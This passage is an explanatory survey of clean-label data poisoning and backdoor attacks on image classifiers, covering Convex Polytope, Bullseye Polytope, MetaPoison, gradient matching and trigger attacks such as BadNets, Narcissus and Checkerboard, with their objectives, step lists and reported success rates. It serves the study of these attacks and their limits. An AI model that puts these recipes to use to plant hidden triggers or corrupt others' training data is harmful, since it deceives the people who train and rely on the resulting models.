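The set of all such averages is the convex polytope of the poisons, which is a segment for two points, a triangle for three, and so on. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) proved this property and its converse, which is that if the target's features lie outside the polytope, some linear classifier gives all the poisons one label and the target another.

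An attack built on this result aims to fix two problems with feature collision. One is that the poison has to match the target on hundreds or thousands of features at once, and the easiest way to do that is often to make the poison look like the target. In one example, the attacker altered pictures of hooks so that a classifier would mistake a fish for a hook, and a fish's tail became visible in one of the poisons.

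Feature collision also works poorly when the attacker doesn't have the victim's extractor. Two networks can extract quite different features from the same image, so a poison that collides with the target in one network may be some distance from it in another.

The Convex Polytope attack uses several poisons p_1, …, p_k and several substitute networks f_1, …, f_m, which the attacker trains as stand-ins for the victim's. It minimises

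½ · Σ_i ‖f_i(x_t) − Σ_j c_ij f_i(p_j)‖² / ‖f_i(x_t)‖²

over both the poisons and the coefficients, while each poison stays within ε of its own base image. For each network i, the coefficients c_ij are zero or positive and add up to one. The expression measures how far the target is from a weighted average of the poisons. Dividing by ‖f_i(x_t)‖² prevents a network with large feature values from dominating the sum. The coefficients may differ between networks, so the target can sit in a different part of the polytope in each.

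Each round of the attack finds the best coefficients for the current poisons, moves the poisons' pixels one step in the direction that lowers the total, and clips the pixels to the perturbation bound. Zhu and colleagues also used dropout, which switches off a random selection of each network's units in every round, so the attacker gets many slightly different networks without having to store them all.

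In an unfamiliar network, the target will almost never be exactly inside the polytope, because five points span at most four dimensions and these networks have hundreds of features. The attack can still work if the target's distance from the polytope is small compared with the poisons' distance from the boundary. Zhu and colleagues argue that the polytope helps here too, because the target can be close to any point of it, whereas feature collision requires the target to be close to one particular poison.

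One experiment compared feature collision with Convex Polytope on CIFAR-10. The victim trained a new last layer on 500 images, 50 from each class. Five of the ship images (1% of the training set) were poisons, with perturbations bounded by 25.5/255. The attacker wanted a frog classified as a ship and tried 50 frogs, one at a time, using 18 substitute networks of six designs. Of the eight victim networks, six shared a design with the substitutes but had different weights, and two had designs absent from the substitutes. Feature collision succeeded no more than half the time on each victim network, while Convex Polytope came close to or exceeded that rate on most.

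The test favoured the attacker in some ways, because the victim had pretrained its extractor on 48,000 other CIFAR-10 images and the attacker trained the substitutes on the same ones. Convex Polytope is also not always better than feature collision. When Schwarzschild and colleagues gave the attacker the victim's extractor and let it poison 250 of 2,500 images, feature collision succeeded 93% of the time and Convex Polytope 49%.

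### Bullseye Polytope: moving the target to the centre

Convex Polytope's objective reaches zero as soon as the target is inside the polytope, so further optimisation doesn't move it any further in. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Bullseye Polytope* that this leaves the target near the edge. The coefficients start out equal but quickly become uneven, because each update favours the poisons already closest to the target. In their tests, some of the five poisons contributed very little by the end.

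Their attack fixes every coefficient at 1/k and optimises only the poisons, again within the perturbation bound:

minimise Σ_i ‖f_i(x_t) − (1/k) · Σ_j f_i(p_j)‖² / ‖f_i(x_t)‖²

The objective is now zero only when the target coincides with the average of the poisons, the centre of the polytope. Feature collision with several poisons instead pulls each one towards the target separately. Suppose a single feature is 0 in one poison, 2 in another and 1 in the target. The Bullseye objective is already zero because the average is 1, but feature collision would keep pushing both poisons towards 1. Zhu and colleagues had described feature collision as the special case of their objective with equal coefficients, and Aghakhani and colleagues corrected this.

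Placing the target at the centre of the poisons is safer for the attacker because an unfamiliar extractor will shift the features somewhat. Suppose two poisons sit at 0 and 10 on a line and the target is at 1. If the victim's extractor shifts the target by 2 relative to the poisons, to -1, it is no longer between them, and the classifier can give it another label. A target at 5 could move by up to 5 in either direction and still be between them.

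Aghakhani and colleagues tested whether the benefit came from centring the target or just from fixing the coefficients in advance. They tried nine other sets of fixed coefficients, from very uneven to nearly equal. The more even sets generally did better, especially against network architectures the attacker had not used, which supports the centring explanation.

Fixing the coefficients also saves a lot of time. With 18 substitute networks and five poisons, Convex Polytope took about 17 hours per target on a graphics processor, about 15 of them spent finding the coefficients. For the same 4,000 rounds, Convex Polytope took an average of 1,002 minutes and Bullseye Polytope took 47. Xu and colleagues left Convex Polytope out of their experiments because a single attack took more than an hour.

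The gain in success rate was more modest. In the same frog-to-ship test, a version of Bullseye Polytope that averages three random dropout draws in each round beat Convex Polytope by 7.44 percentage points. That figure is averaged over all rounds and all eight victim networks, so it partly reflects how quickly Bullseye Polytope improves. After 800 rounds, the basic version of Bullseye Polytope succeeded 42.5% of the time and Convex Polytope 37.25%. The three-draw version did somewhat worse across all 90 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, succeeding 40.83% of the time after 800 rounds, compared with 47.25% for frogs and ships.

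Adding poisons raised the success rate considerably. Out of 500 training images, three poisons (0.6%) gave a success rate of 28%, five (1%) gave 42.5% and ten (2%) gave 57.75%. Aghakhani and colleagues found that extra poisons did not generally bring the polytope's centre any closer to the target. Attacks failed mainly because clean images of the target's own class were close to the target, as in the worked example with the extra fish. The victim's model sometimes put a few of the poisons in that class, which breaks the condition of the weighted-average proof. Extra poisons make it more likely that poisons outnumber the clean images around the target.

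Larger pixel changes help only up to a point. With five poisons, the attack succeeded 4.5% of the time at a bound of 2.55/255, 33% at 7.65/255 and 42.5% at 25.5/255, and raising the bound further made little difference. An attacker who stays below the 8/255 that later benchmarks allow therefore gives up some success but keeps most of it. That is worthwhile if anyone will look at the images, since Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge that their poisons were noticeably noisy at the larger bound.

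### When the attacker lacks the exact photograph

All three attacks, as described so far, depend on knowing the exact target image. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested how much this matters by flipping the target left to right after making the poisons. Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 88% to 40% in a setup where the attacker knew the extractor. A new angle or different light could change the image of a real object even more than flipping does.

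Aghakhani and colleagues reduced this problem by replacing f(x_t) in the objective with the average features of several photographs of the same object. They tested this on turntable photographs, taken every three to four degrees, of 14 cars that clean models recognised more than 90% of the time. The adversarial label was "frog". With the same number of poisons, using five views of a car instead of one raised the success rate by more than 16 percentage points, to 49.56%, on views the attacker had not used. This makes an attack on a physical object more plausible, although the attacker still needs photographs from all around the object.

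### When the attacker lacks the extractor

Positioning poisons in feature space works reliably only when the attacker knows the victim's feature extractor. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark, with 25 poisons (1%) made using a single network, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time when the victim used that same network and 8.5% when the victim used a different architecture. On Tiny ImageNet, with 250 poisons, the rates were 100% and 10.5%.

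Knowing the design of the victim's network hardly helps an attacker who doesn't know its weights. Aghakhani and colleagues tested the benchmark's CIFAR-10 poisons, which were made with one ResNet-18, on a ResNet-18 with different weights. The poisons succeeded 10% of the time, about the same as on unfamiliar designs. The attacker needs either the victim's weights, which are public for many popular extractors, or poisons that work on a wide range of networks.

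Making poisons with several substitute networks helps them work on unfamiliar networks, which is one reason the 18-network experiments gave much better results than the benchmark. In a test by Schwarzschild and colleagues with 100 poisons among 2,500 images (4%), using several networks instead of one raised feature collision's success rate on unfamiliar networks from 5% to 33%.

The attack's success also depends on the substitutes' training data. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained the substitutes and the victim's extractor on non-overlapping sets of CIFAR-10 images, success rates fell to 20–25%, and Bullseye Polytope was hardly better than Convex Polytope. When half the images overlapped, Bullseye Polytope was ahead by about 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the version. Centring the target seems to help when the substitutes' features are similar to the victim's, but it cannot make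 up for substitutes that differ too much.

Even an attacker who has the exact feature extractor doesn't always succeed. In Xu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, Bullseye Polytope's success rate ranged from about 50% on the hardest target images to 95% on the easiest, while feature collision's ranged from about 1% to 28%.

### When the victim retrains the features

The attacks also depend on the extractor staying fixed during training. If the victim retrains all the layers, the network can fit a poison labelled "dog" without moving the boundary. The extractor can change so that the poison's features move back among those of other dogs, while the target's features need not move with them.

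When Zhu and colleagues let the victim retrain every layer, Convex Polytope poisons made for the last layer's features almost never worked. Matching the target's features in several layers at once restored much of the success rate. With that change, the three-draw version of Bullseye Polytope beat Convex Polytope by 26.75 percentage points. The victim still started from a pretrained network rather than training from scratch, so its features were probably fairly similar to those the attacker had planned for.

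## Poisoning a network whose layers are all trained

Attacks that position poisons in feature space usually fail when the victim retrains every layer. Successful attacks choose poisons by how they affect the weights during training.

### Why a single collision fails

Shafahi and colleagues tried feature collision on a scaled-down AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, which classified 74.5% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly. They altered a picture of a frog until its features matched those of a target airplane, added it to the training set with the correct label "frog" and retrained all the layers. Retraining moved the altered picture's features back among those of the other frogs, while the target's features stayed among those of the airplanes.

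The boundary between the two classes hardly moved because the early layers changed instead. The poison resembles an airplane to the network only because these layers react to faint pixel patterns that a person would ignore. Training on the poison with the label "frog" changes the layers until they stop reacting to those patterns, which separates the poison from the target. This process is much like adversarial training, a defence in which the victim trains on adversarial examples with their correct labels.

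### Fifty poisons blended with the target

To prevent this separation, Shafahi and colleagues put some of the target into the poison's pixels. Before running feature collision, they replaced each base image with a blend:

new base image = 0.3 · x_t + 0.7 · x_b

If a pixel's colour value is 200 in the target and 100 in the base image, it is 130 in the blend. To separate such a poison from the target, the network would have to ignore features that are present in the target.

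The attack also needed many poisons made from different base images. In 30 trials with 50 poisons each (0.1% of the training set), about 60% of attacks made the network classify a target bird as a dog. The success rate rose with the number of poisons and was lower when the target made up only 20% of the blend. The network's early layers changed so that the target's features moved in among those of the dogs, while the boundary still barely moved.

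Shafahi and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time in an attack on a single airplane image. The attack failed without the blending, without the feature-collision step, and when all 50 poisons came from the same base image. A test on one image is weak evidence, but the result fits their explanation that a network can learn to disregard one altered frog image more easily than 50 different ones.

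The blended poisons are easier to notice than the ones in later work. A change of 30 in a colour value is nearly four times what a bound of 8/255 allows. Shafahi and colleagues considered the blend hard to recognise in many CIFAR-10 pictures, but acknowledged that frogs blended with airplanes looked less clean than dogs blended with birds.

The victim in this experiment also started with a pretrained network. It had been trained for 200 epochs on clean CIFAR-10 images, and the victim trained it for ten more at a very low learning rate. The attacker knew the pretrained weights, so the features were probably still close to the ones the attacker had planned for. When Huang and colleagues tried feature-collision poisons on networks trained from random weights, none succeeded at any poison budget.

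### MetaPoison: simulating a few training steps

Huang and colleagues' own attack, MetaPoison, was the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch. It returns to the two-level problem and replaces the victim's whole training run with a simulation of two steps. Write T(w; P) for the average training loss on a dataset that contains the poisons P. Starting from some weights w₀, the attacker computes

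w₁ = w₀ − η · ∇T(w₀; P)

w₂ = w₁ − η · ∇T(w₁; P)

and then measures the loss on the target image with the adversarial label at w₂. Both steps depend on the poisons, so the attacker can work backwards through them to find how each colour value affects that loss, and then adjust the poisons to lower it.

Huang and colleagues simulate only two training steps because the nearest steps supply most of the useful gradient. A longer simulation would also fit the poisons too closely to one particular training run.

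An attacker who simulates two training steps from a single starting point learns only what the poisons do at that stage of training. MetaPoison therefore averages the attacker's loss over 24 networks at different stages, from barely trained to about 24 epochs in. After each update of the poisons, every network trains for one more epoch on clean data, and any network that reaches the end of its schedule restarts from new random weights. The attacker repeats this for 60 rounds. The victim trains for 200 epochs, so the simulation covers only the early part of training, and the poisons' effect has to last through the rest.

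In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues tried to get birds classified as dogs. They made a separate set of poisons for each of ten target birds and trained six victim networks on each set. With 500 poisons (1% of the training set), the attack succeeded 72% of the time on ResNet-20, a 20-layer network. Across all the network designs and both pairs of classes, success rates ranged from 40% to 90%. Success rates dropped sharply when the number of poisons fell from 500 to 50 (0.1%), although a single altered dog image was occasionally enough. The perturbation bound was 8/255, but the attacker could also shift the image's colours slightly, so the total change could be larger.

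In the easier 2018 setting, where the victim retrains all layers from pretrained weights, MetaPoison reached 100% success with about 25 poisons (0.05%) and no blending. The poisons did not lie near the target in feature space, or even among images of the target's class, so the attack doesn't work by collision.

The poisons remained fairly effective when the victim used data augmentation or a different learning rate or batch size. They also worked on network designs other than the one used to make them. Poisons made with ResNet-20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on VGG13 and one other design, but poisons made with VGG13 did much worse on ResNet-20.

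Huang and colleagues then tested the attack on Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a classifier on a customer's images without revealing the network or the training method. They uploaded CIFAR-10 with dog images they had poisoned using ResNet-20, and trained two models for each of the ten birds. With 250 poisons (0.5%), more than 15% of the attacks succeeded. That is only a few of the 20 models, but the attacker knew nothing about the victim's network.

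Because MetaPoison optimises the attacker's loss directly, the poisons need not come from the adversarial label's class. One variant used altered bird images to make the network misclassify a target bird, and another used altered airplane images against a target airplane. Any wrong label counted as success. The success rates were 100% and 95% respectively, but the budget was 10% of the training set, as many images as a whole CIFAR-10 class contains. Huang and colleagues also spread 5,000 poisons (10%) evenly over all ten classes, and the target received the adversarial label 40–50% of the time. Spreading poisons this way could help an attacker when each class is small, as in Tiny ImageNet, though it took ten times the budget of the main experiment.

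The drawback is the amount of computation required. Making 500 poisons using Huang and colleagues' small network took about six hours on a graphics processor. Geiping and colleagues calculated that one attack requires as much computation as roughly 8,900 epochs of ordinary training.

### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues avoided simulating training altogether. Their method, gradient matching, uses correctly labelled images to imitate the gradient that the target image would contribute if the attacker could insert it with the adversarial label. For n poisons p_1, …, p_n, all made from images of the adversarial label's class, define

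g_adv(w) = ∇ℓ(x_t, y_adv; w)

g_poison(w) = (1/n) · Σ_j ∇ℓ(p_j, y_adv; w)

If these two gradients were equal at all the weights the network passes through, training on the poisons would have the same effect as training on the mislabelled target. Small perturbations can't achieve that, partly because the lengths of the gradients vary enormously over the course of training. Geiping and colleagues therefore matched only their directions, at one fixed set of weights w:

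minimise 1 − (g_adv · g_poison) / (‖g_adv‖ · ‖g_poison‖)

with every poison within ε of its base image. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Each gradient has one entry for every weight in the network, so the objective takes all the layers into account, whereas feature collision considers only the output of the feature extractor.

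The attack proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker trains or downloads one clean network and keeps its weights fixed.
2. The attacker picks n training images with the adversarial label and gives each a random perturbation within the bound.
3. The program randomly flips and shifts the poisons, as the victim's data augmentation will.
4. It computes g_poison and the objective, and then works out how the objective would change with each colour value.
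5. It moves each colour value one step in the direction that lowers the objective, and clips the result to the bound.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 for 250 rounds, restarts the whole search from eight different random perturbations, and keeps the set of poisons with the lowest objective.

Step 4 requires differentiating twice, first with respect to the weights to get the gradient and then with respect to the pixels to find how they change that gradient. But it uses only the poisons and one network, so the attacker doesn't need the rest of the training set. On full-size ImageNet, the attack took less than four hours on a graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days or more for MetaPoison.

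### What augmentation and restarts contribute

Geiping and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ten random combinations of target image and adversarial label, training eight new victim networks for each. The attacker knew the network design (ResNet-18) but not the victim's starting weights. The attacker could poison 500 training images (1% of the training set), with a perturbation bound of 16/255.

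When neither the attacker nor the victim used augmentation, every attack succeeded. When only the victim did, the random flips and shifts disrupted the poisons and the success rate fell to 32.5%. It rose to 91.25% when the attacker applied the same random changes while crafting the poisons. With ten combinations, the standard errors are large (12 and 6 percentage points), but the two rates differ by 58.75 points.

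Restarts help because the search can get stuck with a poor set of poisons. The attacker can compare the eight results by their objective values, without training a victim network. Shortening the search from 250 rounds to 50 reduced the success rate to 40%. The success rate also fell, to 61.25%, when the attacker matched the gradients' lengths as well as their directions, although this version did better on networks with very few units per layer.

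In a comparison under the same bound and budget, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time on ResNet-18, MetaPoison 42.5%, Bullseye Polytope's objective 3.75% and feature collision 1.25%. Geiping and colleagues note that MetaPoison's settings suited its original perturbation limits, so better tuning might have improved its score. On a six-layer network with a very loose bound of 32/255, Bullseye Polytope's objective reached 78.75% and gradient matching 86.25%. Positioning poisons in feature space can therefore work on a shallow network trained from scratch, but it mostly fails on a deeper one.

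Xu and colleagues found that gradient matching's success rate varied widely across 100 CIFAR-10 airplanes used as targets, which these averages don't show. Attacking several images at once is harder than attacking one. With 500 poisons each time, Geiping and colleagues' success rate per target fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four. The model's accuracy on other images changed by only about 0.1 percentage points.

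### Why the victim's training can lower the attacker's loss

The victim updates the weights by w ← w − η · g_train, where η is the learning rate and g_train is the gradient of the training loss. A small step changes the attacker's loss by about −η · (g_adv · g_train), where g_adv is the gradient of the attacker's loss. If the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart, their dot product is positive and the attacker's loss falls, even though the victim is only trying to fit the training set.

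Suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and the attacker's loss is ½(w₁² + w₂²). At the weights (3, 4), the loss is 12.5 and its gradient is (3, 4). The table shows one training step with a learning rate of 0.1 for two possible training gradients.

| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Training gradient | (4, 3) | (3, −4) |
| Product with the attacker's gradient | 24 | −7 |
| Cosine | 0.96 | −0.28 |
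| Weights after the step | (2.6, 3.7) | (2.7, 4.4) |
| Attacker's loss after the step | 10.225 | 13.325 |

Both training gradients have length 5, so a small step lowers the training loss by the same amount in either case. The victim can't tell from the training loss which case is happening.

The step must not be too long. With a learning rate of 2, the aligned gradient would carry the weights past the low point to (−5, −2), where the attacker's loss is 14.5, higher than at the start. Geiping and colleagues proved that a step lowers the attacker's loss if

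η · C < cosine · ‖g_adv‖ / ‖g_train‖

where C limits how fast the attacker's gradient can change as the weights move. (Their main text prints the ratio of lengths upside down, but the proof in the appendix has it right.) In the example C is 1 and both gradients have length 5, so any learning rate below 0.96 is safe.

They also proved that if every training step meets this condition, and the cosine eventually stays above some fixed positive number, the attacker's gradient shrinks to zero. Training then approaches a point where small changes to the weights have little effect on the attacker's loss.

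### What the argument leaves unproved

The proof assumes that the gradients are aligned throughout training, but the attacker aligns them at only one set of weights, and the alignment can disappear as the weights move. Suppose the training gradient in the example stays at (4, 3). The attacker's loss falls for ten steps and reaches 1.0 at the weights (−1, 1). The attacker's gradient there is (−1, 1), and its dot product with the training gradient is −1, so the eleventh step raises the loss to 1.225. The attacker crafts the poisons for the weights of an already trained network, but a real victim starts from random weights and takes tens of thousands of steps.

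The proof also concerns the gradient of the entire training loss, while the attacker controls only the poisons' part of it. Suppose the clean images contribute (3, −4) to the training gradient and the poisons contribute (0.4, 0.3). The poisons' gradient is well aligned with the attacker's gradient of (3, 4), but the total is (3.4, −3.7). Its dot product with the attacker's gradient is −4.6, so the attacker's loss rises. If the clean contribution shrinks to (0.3, −0.4), the total becomes (0.7, −0.1) and the dot product is 1.7, so the attacker's loss falls. This could well happen late in training, when the network already fits most clean images, but the poisons' gradients also shrink once the network fits them.

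The proof covers only plain gradient descent on the full dataset, but in practice the victim trains on random batches. With 500 poisons in CIFAR-10 and 128 images per batch, about 28% of batches contain no poison. Even if the attacker's gradient shrinks to zero, the attack can fail, because the loss can level off while the network still classifies the target correctly.

The stronger support is therefore experimental. Geiping and colleagues tracked the average cosine similarity between the attacker's gradient and the training gradient for a clean and a poisoned ResNet-18. Early in training it was positive for both. Later it turned negative for the clean network, meaning that ordinary training was raising the attacker's loss. It stayed positive for the poisoned network, so the alignment carried over to weights that the attacker had never seen.

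Gradient alignment is guaranteed to carry over to other weights in one case, when the perturbation is unbounded. The best poison is then the target image itself, and its gradient matches the attacker's at every set of weights. Tighter bounds move the attacker away from this case, and no one has proved how much of the alignment remains at a bound of 8/255.

### Later variants

Researchers still regularly use gradient matching. Han and colleagues used it in 2026 to attack networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet. Newer work has mostly tried to make the poisons less dependent on one set of weights, or to choose better base images.

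*Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) addressed the first problem with a method called SAPA. Before computing the attacker's gradient, SAPA moves the weights a short distance (0.05) in the direction that raises the attacker's loss the most. It then matches the poisons to the gradient at this less favourable point. Poisons that work there should also work on other networks that the victim's training might produce. The change adds little computation, whereas averaging over many networks takes a lot.

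Their tests on CIFAR-10 used ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The numbers are success rates in percent.

| Perturbation bound | Poisons | MetaPoison | Gradient matching | Gradient matching with SAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 500 (1%) | 42.5 | 72.9 | 80.1 |
| 16/255 | 100 (0.2%) | 30.7 | 63.4 | 70.8 |
| 8/255 | 500 (1%) | 28.1 | 35.4 | 48.4 |
| 8/255 | 100 (0.2%) | 19.4 | 26.8 | 31.5 |
| 4/255 | 500 (1%) | 5.2 | 10.3 | 16.7 |
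| 4/255 | 100 (0.2%) | 3.9 | 6.4 | 11.2 |

The gain of 13 percentage points at 8/255 with 500 poisons is about three times its standard error. The other five gains are each less than twice their standard errors, so none is convincing alone, but all six favor SAPA. SAPA also raised the success rate from 42.9% to 47.6% at the 16/255 bound when the victim used VGG11, a different network design.

Gradient matching did worse here than in its original paper, with 72.9% instead of about 90% at the same bound and budget. He and colleagues attribute the drop to longer training, since their victims trained for 160 epochs and the original ones for 40. This matters for judging the threat because 40 epochs is short for CIFAR-10, and a victim who wants good accuracy will often train for longer.

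*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) revived the influence functions that Koh and Liang had used on images of dogs and fish, with a faster approximation suited to networks whose layers are all trained. Gradient matching picks its base images from the adversarial label's class, whereas Infusion alters the training images, of any class, that it estimates have the most influence on the target's prediction. Altering randomly chosen images had a much weaker effect.

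Rosser and colleagues altered 100 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images (0.2%) and tried each of the ten labels as the target for each of 200 test images. The share of cases in which the network predicted the target label rose from 10% to 37%. The starting share is always 10%, because the network predicts exactly one of the ten labels for each image. In the 1,800 cases where the network did not already predict the target label, the attack changed the prediction to that label 547 times (30%).

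That figure is not comparable with the success rates for training from scratch. The victim was a very small network that had trained for nine epochs on clean data and then trained for only one more on the altered images. The effect generally shrank when Rosser and colleagues started the retraining earlier, and it carried over only weakly to a different network design. They also used a nominal perturbation limit of 1.0, with 50 steps of 0.001, instead of a standard bound such as 8/255. Infusion offers a better way to choose which images to alter, but it hasn't shown an advantage over gradient matching when the victim trains from scratch.

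## Triggers and attacks on overall accuracy

Targeted attacks such as gradient matching get weaker as the attacker adds targets. An attacker who wants many images misclassified can instead use a backdoor attack, which relies on a shared trigger, a pattern such as a small coloured square. Training on the poisons links the trigger to the adversarial label, and the attacker later adds the trigger to any image they want misclassified. For backdoor attacks, the attack success rate is the share of test images from other classes that receive the adversarial label when the trigger is added.

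### BadNets and dirty-label triggers

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a company that trains networks for customers and secretly adds a backdoor. This attacker controls the whole training process, including the data, the learning rate and the final weights. The customer accepts the network only if it is accurate enough on a private set of test images. In one experiment, a backdoored detector reliably reacted to triggers such as a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign, while its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%.

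The same method works for an attacker who can only supply training data. For example, the attacker can paste a trigger, such as a square in the corner, onto images from various classes and label them all "bird". A truck has little in common with a bird, so the square is the easiest feature for the network to learn.

*Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured how much wrong labels matter. With 25 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 (0.05% of the training set), a BadNets trigger succeeded 88.1% of the time when the images were mislabelled. It succeeded 2.6% of the time when they were correctly labelled birds, because the network can recognise those pictures without the trigger. Wrong labels were not enough on Tiny ImageNet, where both versions succeeded less than 0.5% of the time with 50 poisoned images (0.05%).

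### Using images that are hard to recognise

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019) strengthened clean-label triggers by making the rest of the image harder to classify. Before adding the trigger, they either turned the image into an adversarial example or used an image generator to blend in features of another class.

This helps because an image affects the weights much more when the network gets it wrong, which is also why the insertion attack works. The altered images all share the trigger, so learning it is an easy way to lower the loss on them.

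With 75 poisons (0.15% of the training set), the adversarial-example version succeeded more than half the time for five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Adding the trigger to unaltered images had little effect with fewer than 300 poisons (0.6%). Larger alterations made the attack stronger but the labels less plausible, and so less likely to pass inspection.

Some images are hard to recognise without any alteration. Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2025), in *Wicked Oddities*, looked for them with a public pretrained feature extractor f. They scored each image x in the adversarial label's class by its average distance from its 50 nearest neighbours x_j in that class:

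s(x) = (1/50) · Σ_j (1 − cosine of the angle between f(x) and f(x_j))

The attacker adds the trigger to the images with the highest scores. This requires no images from other classes and no training. The table shows success rates in percent for 250 poisoned images (0.5% of CIFAR-10, or 5% of one class) against a ResNet-18.

| Trigger | Random images | Highest-scoring images |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 30.8 | 90.0 |
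| Second picture blended in (Blended) | 28.9 | 47.7 |
| Wave pattern (SIG) | 50.3 | 81.7 |

The gains are large, but they depend on the dataset. On a set of German traffic signs, the best selection method raised the patch trigger's success rate only from 5.7% to 10.4%. The patch is also plainly visible in every poisoned image, so a curator who checks the images as well as the labels could notice it.

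### Hiding the trigger from the training set

The attacker can also keep the trigger out of the training images altogether. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2020), Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash adapted the idea behind feature collision. They started with images of the adversarial label's class and altered them slightly, so that their features came close to those of images from another class with the trigger pasted on:

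minimise ‖f(p) − f(x_s with trigger)‖², with p within ε of its base image

Here p is the poison and x_s is an image from the source class, the one class whose images the attacker wants misclassified. If x_s is a truck and the base image is a bird, the poison still looks like a bird and has the correct label. The attacker reveals the trigger only at test time, by pasting it onto a truck.

This attack has the same weakness as feature collision. Zeng and colleagues point out that its original tests used transfer learning with a feature extractor that the attacker knew. When they trained the victim model from scratch and poisoned 0.05% of the training set, the attack succeeded 4.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 (25 poisons) and 2.5% on Tiny ImageNet (50 poisons). Sleeper Agent, a 2022 attack that uses gradient matching instead of feature matching, did little better, at 6.0% and 4.0%. These poison counts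 are far smaller than the 500 that gradient matching usually uses, so the test mainly shows that hidden triggers need more poisons.

### Narcissus: optimising the trigger

The attacks so far use an arbitrary trigger. Narcissus instead searches for a pattern that already resembles the adversarial label's class from the network's point of view. It finds one pattern δ for the whole class:

minimise Σ ℓ(x + δ, y_adv; w_sub), with every value of δ between −ε and ε

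The sum runs over the attacker's images x of that class, and w_sub are the weights of a substitute network. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker trains the substitute on a public dataset with other classes. Zeng and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet when attacking CIFAR-10, and an object dataset called Caltech-256 when attacking Tiny ImageNet.
2. The attacker trains it for five more epochs on images of the adversarial label's class.
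3. The program adjusts δ for about 1,000 rounds and clips it to the perturbation bound after each one.
4. The attacker adds δ to a few images of the class and leaves their labels alone.
5. At test time, the attacker multiplies δ by three and adds it to any image.

The attacker never sees the victim's other classes, so the attack would suit someone who contributes photographs of one person to a face-recognition dataset. With a bound of 16/255 in training and 48/255 at test time, Narcissus succeeded 97.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisons (0.05%) and 85.8% of the time on Tiny ImageNet with 50 poisons (0.05%, or 10% of one class). Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points, respectively.

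Other researchers have had less success with Narcissus. When Nguyen and colleagues ran it with 25 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, it succeeded 56.2% of the time. Choosing hard images raised this to 89.7%, and choosing easy ones lowered it to 13.1%. In a 2026 comparison that limited the trigger to 10/255 in both training and testing, Narcissus succeeded only 0.5% of the time with 20 poisons (0.04%). The weaker trigger probably explains much of that drop. But even with its published settings and 500 poisons (1%), Narcissus succeeded only 50.1% of the time in the same comparison, so the original figure may depend on details that are hard to reproduce.

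### Checkerboard: deriving the trigger

That comparison comes from Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, who worked out a trigger without any data or training. They reasoned that a network will learn a pattern easily if it shifts images in a direction in which natural images hardly vary. If C is the covariance matrix of natural images, which records how their colour values vary together, the aim is to

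maximise δᵀ C⁻¹ δ, with every value of δ between −1 and 1

The attacker doesn't know C, but neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar brightness. Yang and colleagues therefore used the same brightness change g_i for all three colours of pixel i and replaced the expression with

λ · Σ (g_i − g_j)² + β · Σ g_i²

The first sum runs over all pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours, the second runs over all pixels, and λ and β are positive constants. A squared difference is at most 4, reached when one neighbour is 1 and the other is −1. A checkerboard reaches this maximum for every pair and also maximises the second sum. The only other solution is the same checkerboard with light and dark swapped.

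With a trigger strength of 10/255, the attacker adds 10 to the colour values of every "white" pixel in a checkerboard pattern and subtracts 10 from those of every "black" one. Data augmentation does little to disrupt this pattern, since flipping or shifting a checkerboard gives another checkerboard.

With 20 poisons (0.04%) and the same strength at test time, the attack succeeded 95.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 when the adversarial label was "airplane", and 93.0% on average over all ten classes. With a single poison (0.002%), it succeeded 74.4% of the time. Yang and colleagues didn't test Tiny ImageNet. On 100 classes of full-size ImageNet, the attack needed a strength of 16/255 and 520 poisons (0.4%, or 40% of one class) to succeed 83.8% of the time.

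The derivation predicts fairly well which patterns work, but it doesn't capture everything about training. Under the same conditions as the 95.7% result, random noise succeeded 0.6% of the time and a checkerboard of 2×2-pixel blocks 33.9%. Vertical stripes reached 84.0% and horizontal stripes 58.4%, although the formula gives them equal scores on a square image.

The advantage over other attacks is also largest at very small budgets. With 500 poisons (1%), five of nine rival attacks exceeded 90% success using their published settings. Because a fine checkerboard blurs easily, strong blurring cut its success rate on CIFAR-10 to almost zero. The attacker could recover 51–71% by switching to 2×2 blocks and using 100 poisons (0.2%).

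### Changing only the labels

The reverse approach changes only the labels of training images. FLIP, described earlier, chooses wrong labels that imitate the effect of an ordinary trigger. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a feature that some of the images already have as the trigger. In CIFAR-10, this feature is mostly colour.

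The GCB method finds the feature by training three networks together. A generator produces two versions of each image, a recognition network learns to tell the versions apart, and a third network pushes the generator to keep both realistic. The generator therefore has to find a natural variation that is easy to recognise. All three networks also receive the image's true class, which encourages variation within each class, such as in colouring, instead of changes that turn a horse into a cat.

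The attacker then runs the recognition network on the real training images and gives the adversarial label to those that show the feature most strongly. At test time, the generator adds the feature to a new image. Xu, Yang and colleagues proved a simple bound on the result:

success rate ≥ 1 − a − b

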